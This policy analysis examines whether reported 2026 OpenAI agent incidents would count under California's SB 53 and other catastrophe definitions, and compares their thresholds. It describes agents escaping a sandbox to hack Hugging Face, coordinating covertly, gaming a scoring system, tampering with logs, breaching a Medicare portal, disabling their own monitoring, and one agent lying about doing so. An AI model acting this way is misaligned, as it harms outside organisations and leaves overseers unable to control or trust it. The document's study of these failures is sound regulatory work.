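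## The 2026 OpenAI agent incidents: serious events without mass casualties

In 2026, AI agents acting against their developers' wishes caused separate incidents with clear dates, which are much easier to report than a gradual loss of influence. None of the three OpenAI cases below is known to have killed or injured anyone. SB 53 covers unreleased models, so OpenAI had no equivalent of the research exemption it might claim in the EU. Whether it had to report an incident depended on the harm done, or on the clause about models that deceive their developer.

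### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. Agents running on those models left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

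Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had shared an unsanctioned message board. Around 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI first said the models were trying to get the test answers. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they had found a way to cheat within four hours and then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

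The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for an August 10 legislative hearing, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions over five days. The agents entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems, but the paper doesn't estimate the damage in dollars. The actions would have had to cause an average of about $57,000 of damage each to reach SB 53's $1 billion threshold. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

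The agents' conduct fits two of SB 53's three pathways to catastrophe, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The attack falls outside the law's definition of catastrophe only because it did too little harm. The duty to report a loss of control doesn't apply either, because nobody was hurt.

The deception clause, which requires both an attempt to subvert controls or monitoring and a materially increased catastrophic risk, is harder to rule out. In AGORA's copy of the act, the clause's exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exception probably doesn't apply, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

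A court could go either way on two remaining points. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, which looks like an attempt to deceive monitors, but fooling a scoring system may not count as subverting a control. OpenAI could also argue that agents seeking a better test result don't make a disaster with more than 50 casualties materially more likely. The obvious reply is that hundreds of agents willing to attack a company for a better score could do far more harm by attacking a hospital network for the same reason.

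Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke more than two weeks before the investigators published their findings about the logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether this incident involved deception. The hearing's background paper omits the deception clause and lists only incidents with deaths, injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

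OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. It doesn't seem to have announced a report under SB 53, and the public couldn't easily check whether it filed one, because the act exempts such reports from the public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. On Snow's reading, the first summary will have no reason to include the OpenAI incident.

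### An Australian health portal

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

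The breach is easier to classify under SB 53, which does not exclude it because of the portal's location. Nobody has reported a death or injury, and the public accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. Reading medical records is a serious intrusion, but it leaves the records in place, so it is hard to call it damage to or loss of property, let alone $1 billion of it. If the agent had altered a patient's record and the patient had died of the wrong treatment, that death would probably have made the breach reportable as a loss of control.

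Even then, Australia might not have heard much sooner, because the report would have gone to California. The act lets state officials pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. OpenAI would have had to alert the Australian police or a similar authority only if there had been an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell an organisation that a model has entered its systems.

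### Agents that switched off their own monitoring

In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

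Nobody was hurt and no property was damaged, so whether the incidents qualify depends on the deception clause. The clause covers monitoring, and its exception for evaluations doesn't apply because the agents were doing ordinary work. But an agent that openly turns off an alert because it thinks it has permission hasn't deceived anyone. The agent that lied is a closer case. The clause requires deception *in order to* subvert monitoring, and OpenAI could say that the lie came afterwards. However, a lie can also keep monitoring switched off. If an engineer asks whether the alerts are working and the agent says yes, the engineer has no reason to turn them back on.

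The remaining condition, "materially increased catastrophic risk", has no agreed meaning. If the episode showed that the yearly chance of a disaster with more than 50 casualties was 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the estimated risk would double but rise by only a thousandth of a percentage point. SB 53 doesn't specify whether "materially" refers to the ratio or the difference. Neither OpenAI nor the Office of Emergency Services seems to have stated publicly whether these cases were reportable. They fit the clause better than the Hugging Face attack does, and a regulator testing the clause's meaning should start with the case in which the agent lied.

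### California sues under other laws

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the unfair competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. It does not cite SB 53. Neither of the cited laws sets a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage.

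The complaint alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It says OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. The two counts may not measure the same thing, but the gap suggests how much voluntary reporting can leave out.

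Even without casualties, SB 53 might have supported part of this case through its rules on following a published framework and against misleading statements. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, had already accused OpenAI of breaking the act's publication rules by releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). But SB 53 provides only for modest fines. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which the older laws allow. The unfair competition law can also cover breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case that way.

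OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and built a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions. He is right that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the attack and found three cases in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems. This gives OpenAI some defence against the charge that it was unusually careless, but doesn't answer the charge that it misled people.

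Four advocacy groups had already filed a broader suit on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, also under the unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions the Australian breach, a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. Most of these events would seem trivial if measured by deaths or dollar damage.

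### A lower number or a different trigger?

Lowering SB 53's casualty threshold from more than 50 people to one would not have made either break-in reportable, because neither is known to have hurt anyone. The main responses were calls for other measures.

Fifteen state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI in early August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), and Alabama followed with a subpoena. In September, Scott Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois called the incident a "warning shot" and asked companies for an industry-wide safety pact, as KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

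Wiener also told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He has a good case, because that bill required reporting of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the act's yearly review doesn't cover the definitions at issue here.

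OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Both break-ins fit that description, regardless of how much damage they caused. OpenAI has also asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, and such a rule could cover the monitoring cases too. Darren Kimura, who runs a company selling AI control systems, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that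 compliance costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. His objection has some force against constant monitoring, which uses a lot of computing power, but much less against a duty to send a notice.

Aviation and nuclear safety rules have long required reports of dangerous events that harmed nobody. American aircraft operators must immediately notify federal investigators of an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if everyone lands safely. Nuclear plant operators must report certain emergency shutdowns to their regulator within hours, even if no radiation escapes. The rules list the types of event to report, so operators don't have to forecast a death toll first.

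Accidents often follow near misses with the same cause. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA jet hit the ridge after the same misunderstanding, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which pilots of any airline can report such mistakes.

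METR has proposed something similar for AI. According to The Decoder, it wants companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases, ideally through independent researchers, to find out what motives drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Investigators' access would need a legal basis. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, terms that air crash investigators don't have to accept from an airline.

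A near-miss rule for AI could list events such as a model entering an outside system without permission or disabling its own monitoring. All three of OpenAI's incidents would qualify, without anyone having to decide whether they "materially increased" risk. The FRONTIER Act's duty to report any loss of control already covers much of this. The number of reports looks manageable for a single company: even if all of OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control happened in 2026, that is about two reports a week. But the advocacy groups allege thousands of events across the industry, and a regulator receiving that many would need to use a short form for minor cases and fully investigate only a few.

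Drafters would also have to decide how far a report can be used against the company that files it. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it to the NASA system within ten days. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own count of its losses of control, and other developers may conclude that it is safer not to count. A better rule would waive fines for events that a developer reports on time, but keep them for concealment and for repeating a failure it has already reported. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could then avoid responsibility for careless testing by reporting what happened.

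## The same events under every definition

California treats a cyberattack that hurts nobody as a catastrophe only if it destroys more than $1 billion of property, and an attack on people only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50. Any definition with both a casualty threshold and a dollar threshold implies an exchange rate between lives and money, and that rate varies a hundredfold between texts.

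### From $1 million to $100 million a person

The rate is a text's money threshold divided by its casualty threshold. It is lowest in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and in the middle in New York's original RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives only ranges, "thousands" of people and "hundreds of billions" of dollars, so the table uses the low end of each.

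| Text | People | Money | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion of economic loss | $1 million |
| New York, 2025 text | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion in money or property | $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion of property | $20 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2,000 deaths or grave injuries | $200 billion of economic damage | $100 million |

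American officials compare money with deaths using the value of a statistical life, for example when deciding whether a safer road junction justifies its cost. The figure is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks, so it isn't the price of any particular person. If a million people would each pay $14.20 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million as the current figure, for 2025.

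At that rate, SB 53's $1 billion corresponds to about 70 deaths, so the law sets a slightly higher bar for cyberattacks than for attacks that kill people. New York's 2025 text set a higher bar for attacks that kill people, since its threshold of 100 deaths corresponds to $1.42 billion.

The comparison changes a great deal when victims are seriously injured rather than killed. American transport officials value preventing a serious injury at $1.5 million, about a tenth of the value of preventing a death. By this measure, an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would do about $76 million of harm, yet it would exceed California's threshold. A cyberattack that hurt nobody would have to do 13 times as much harm to exceed it. The Future of Life Institute's model bill partly avoids this problem by setting separate thresholds of 100 deaths and 500 injuries, so that five injuries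 count as much as one death.

The exchange rate is weak evidence of how much the drafters value a life. California's rate doubled in September 2025 because legislators halved the casualty figure, and nobody suggested that lives had become more valuable. The texts also count different losses, with OpenAI including every economic loss and California only property damage. If a disaster cost $200 billion in total but only $40 billion was property damage, OpenAI's rate would fall to $20 million, the same as California's. OpenAI's ranges are also loose enough that 9,000 casualties and $200 billion, a rate of $22 million, would fit equally well.

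Relative to world totals, Bostrom and Ćirković's money threshold was much harder to reach than their death threshold, even though $1 million per death looks low. In 2008, $10 trillion was about a sixth of the world's annual output, while 10 million people were about 0.15% of its population. Their lower figures, 10,000 deaths and $10 billion, are a thousand times smaller but also work out to $1 million per death.

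The rate is more useful for checking whether a law treats different harms consistently. To match 50 deaths at the government's valuation, California's property threshold would have to be $710 million. The valuation rose from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, or about 3.5% a year. At that pace it will pass $20 million around 2035. After that, SB 53 will set a higher bar for attacks that kill people than for those that destroy property, unless legislators change the figures.

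### Nine events

The next table shows whether nine imaginary events would count under six definitions once they had happened. A question mark means that informed people could reasonably disagree.

The results depend on some assumptions:

- In the chemical attacks, a model gave expert-level help, and the dead were the only casualties.
- A model carried out the cyberattacks and the frauds without supervision. Each fraud took about $20,000.
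- The dictator's AI systems obey the dictator, and nobody dies in the takeover.
- Extinction follows when a model that has escaped control releases an engineered virus.

In the EU column, "risk" means a systemic risk and "incident" means a serious incident. The insurers' column uses Swiss Re's criteria for physical disasters and PCS's $250 million threshold for cyberattacks.

| Event | SB 53 | EU | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Insurers | EM-DAT | Lost potential |
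|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack kills 45 | No | Both | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chemical attack kills 5,000 | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cyberattack destroys $900 million of property | No | Both | No | Yes? | No? | No |
| Cyberattack costs $3 billion in lost trade | No? | Risk | No | Yes? | No? | No |
| A million frauds take $20 billion | No? | Both? | No | No? | No | No |
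| 200 suicides linked to chatbots in a year | No | Incident? | No | No | No | No |
| Model escapes control, nobody hurt | No? | Risk | No | No | No | No? |
| Permanent dictatorship, nobody killed | No | Both? | Yes? | No | No | Yes? |
| Extinction | Yes | Both | Yes | Yes? | No? | Yes? |

EM-DAT has a threshold of only ten deaths, but none of these events definitely qualifies. It excludes the attack that kills 5,000 because it records accidents and natural disasters, not attacks. The cyberattacks are less clear because a model that attacks without human instruction is partly like a malfunctioning machine. If the database's staff classified them as accidents, they could qualify by affecting at least 100 people.

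SB 53 excludes the smaller chemical attack, which kills 45 people, only because the example unrealistically assumes that everyone who was badly hurt died. Six seriously injured survivors would bring the total to 51 and meet the threshold. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people and sent thousands to hospital, so a real chemical attack with 45 deaths would almost certainly meet it.

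**Lost trade.** The July 2025 draft of SB 53 counted damage to "rights in money or property", according to California Assembly staff, but the enacted law counts only damage to or loss of property. A shop that can't take card payments for a week loses sales that no customer owed it, which are hard to call property under either wording. A supplier whose customer cancels a signed contract has a better claim to have lost property, because the act includes intangible property. Insurers often cover lost income, so this attack would reach the $250 million threshold if policies covered about a twelfth of the loss. The attack that destroyed $900 million of property would reach it only if policies covered more than a quarter of the loss.

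**The frauds.** At the government's valuation of a life, $20 billion corresponds to about 1,400 deaths. The loss is 20 times SB 53's property threshold, and the law's list of crimes includes theft by false pretence. But the developer would say that the million frauds are separate incidents of $20,000 each, and a prosecutor could reply that one model ran them all as a single campaign. In Europe, the frauds might count as harmful manipulation of a large population, though a company could say that much weaker models can run scams too. OpenAI's framework excludes them because its threshold is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, which means at least $200 billion.

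Only the EU's definition of a serious incident is likely to cover the suicides, because it applies to a single death and to indirect causes. A company could still dispute the link between its AI and each death, since many things usually contribute to a suicide.

**The escape.** SB 53 defines a risk, so a model still at large could pose a catastrophic risk even if it has hurt nobody. The developer would have to consider that in its assessments, but would have to report the escape only if the deception clause applied. OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that a model able to bypass its sandbox and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk, but it treats this as a dangerous capability rather than as severe harm. OpenAI still acted after the Hugging Face break-in, although it had caused no severe harm. In August the company still had a significant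 number of research workloads on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

An escape could also be an existential catastrophe that nobody recognises at the time. If the model seized control ten years later, and nobody could have stopped it once it was out, Ord would date the catastrophe from the escape.

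OpenAI's framework might cover the dictatorship through economic damage, but only if lost growth counts as damage. The world produces more than $110 trillion a year, so $200 billion is less than 0.2% of annual output, and a regime that slowed growth slightly could cost that much every year. Even if the framework covers the dictatorship, OpenAI has no tracked category for helping someone seize power, so its tests might miss the danger.

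Bostrom and Ćirković rate how badly a disaster affects each person, and they use "terminal" for both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. Life under a brutal permanent dictatorship could therefore rank with death. They add that some fates, such as permanent slavery or mind control, might be worse than death.

**Extinction.** An insurer's definition would technically cover extinction, but nobody would be left to make or pay a claim. Lost potential has a question mark because Torres objects that Bostrom's wording might not count extinction if the escaped model went on to build a flourishing civilisation.

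### Changing one clause at a time

As enacted, SB 53 clearly covers only the larger chemical attack and extinction. The next table shows what would happen if legislators changed only its definition.

| Change to SB 53 | Events the law would newly cover |
|---|---|
| Threshold of more than 10 people | The chemical attack that kills 45 |
| Threshold of more than 1,000 people | None, and none would drop out |
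| No single-incident rule | The frauds |
| No listed pathways | None |
| All economic losses count, not just property | The cyberattack that costs $3 billion in trade |
| Irreversible loss of control also counts | The escape, if nobody can recapture the model |
| No single-incident rule and no listed pathways | The frauds and the suicides |

Any casualty threshold from "more than 45" to "more than 4,999" gives the same results for these nine events. Lowering it to a single death would add only the smaller chemical attack. The suicides would then meet the threshold, but the list of pathways would still exclude them, and the other excluded events kill nobody. If legislators lowered the property threshold in proportion, a casualty threshold of 10 would come with a property threshold of $200 million, and the $900 million cyberattack would count too.

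SB 53 excludes or probably excludes seven of the events. Three of them, the lost trade, the escape and the dictatorship, do not qualify because the law counts only casualties and property damage, and none of them involves enough of either to meet any plausible threshold. The smaller chemical attack and the $900 million cyberattack fall just short of a numerical threshold. The single-incident rule alone excludes the frauds, and both that rule and the pathways exclude the suicides.

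The list of pathways would look more important with other examples. It is the only clause that excludes the truck bomb that kills 200 people and, probably, the chemical plant accident that kills 60. A list of nine events can't show how often each clause would matter, because nobody knows how common each kind of event will be.

If legislators removed the single-incident rule, they would also have to decide over what period to add up the harm, and whether to add it up for each model or for each developer. For example, if the model that helped the smaller chemical attack also helped another attacker kill six people, the combined toll would be 51.

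New York's 2025 text had no single-incident rule, and its list of crimes was much longer than California's. The frauds would clearly have qualified, since stolen money is damage to "rights in money". The suicides might also have qualified, because New York treats recklessly causing a death, or intentionally helping someone to commit suicide, as manslaughter, and the text covered crimes of recklessness and intent.

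The developer would still have had a defence. For harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor", the New York text also required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor, that the person's conduct be foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and that better design or safeguards could have prevented the harm. A court would have had to decide whether someone who dies by suicide is an intervening actor. The question no longer arises because New York adopted California's definition in March 2026.

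If legislators made irreversibility an extra requirement, SB 53 would still cover both events it covers now, because deaths are irreversible. But it would exclude disasters such as a cyberattack that wiped $3 billion of data, if companies restored the data from backups within a week. That would be a poor result, since the next attack might destroy the backups too.

If legislators instead made irreversible harm an alternative to the casualty and property thresholds, a single murder by an unsupervised model would count as a catastrophe, because every death is irreversible. They would need narrower wording, such as an irreversible loss of people's ability to control a government, an essential service or the model itself. That would cover an escaped model whose copies run on computers nobody can find, but not one that engineers shut down the same evening.

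Even this wording wouldn't cover the dictatorship if the list of pathways stayed as it is. The dictator's AI systems never evade their user's control, because the dictator is the user. To cover the takeover, legislators would have to add both the irreversibility test and a pathway for helping someone seize power illegally.
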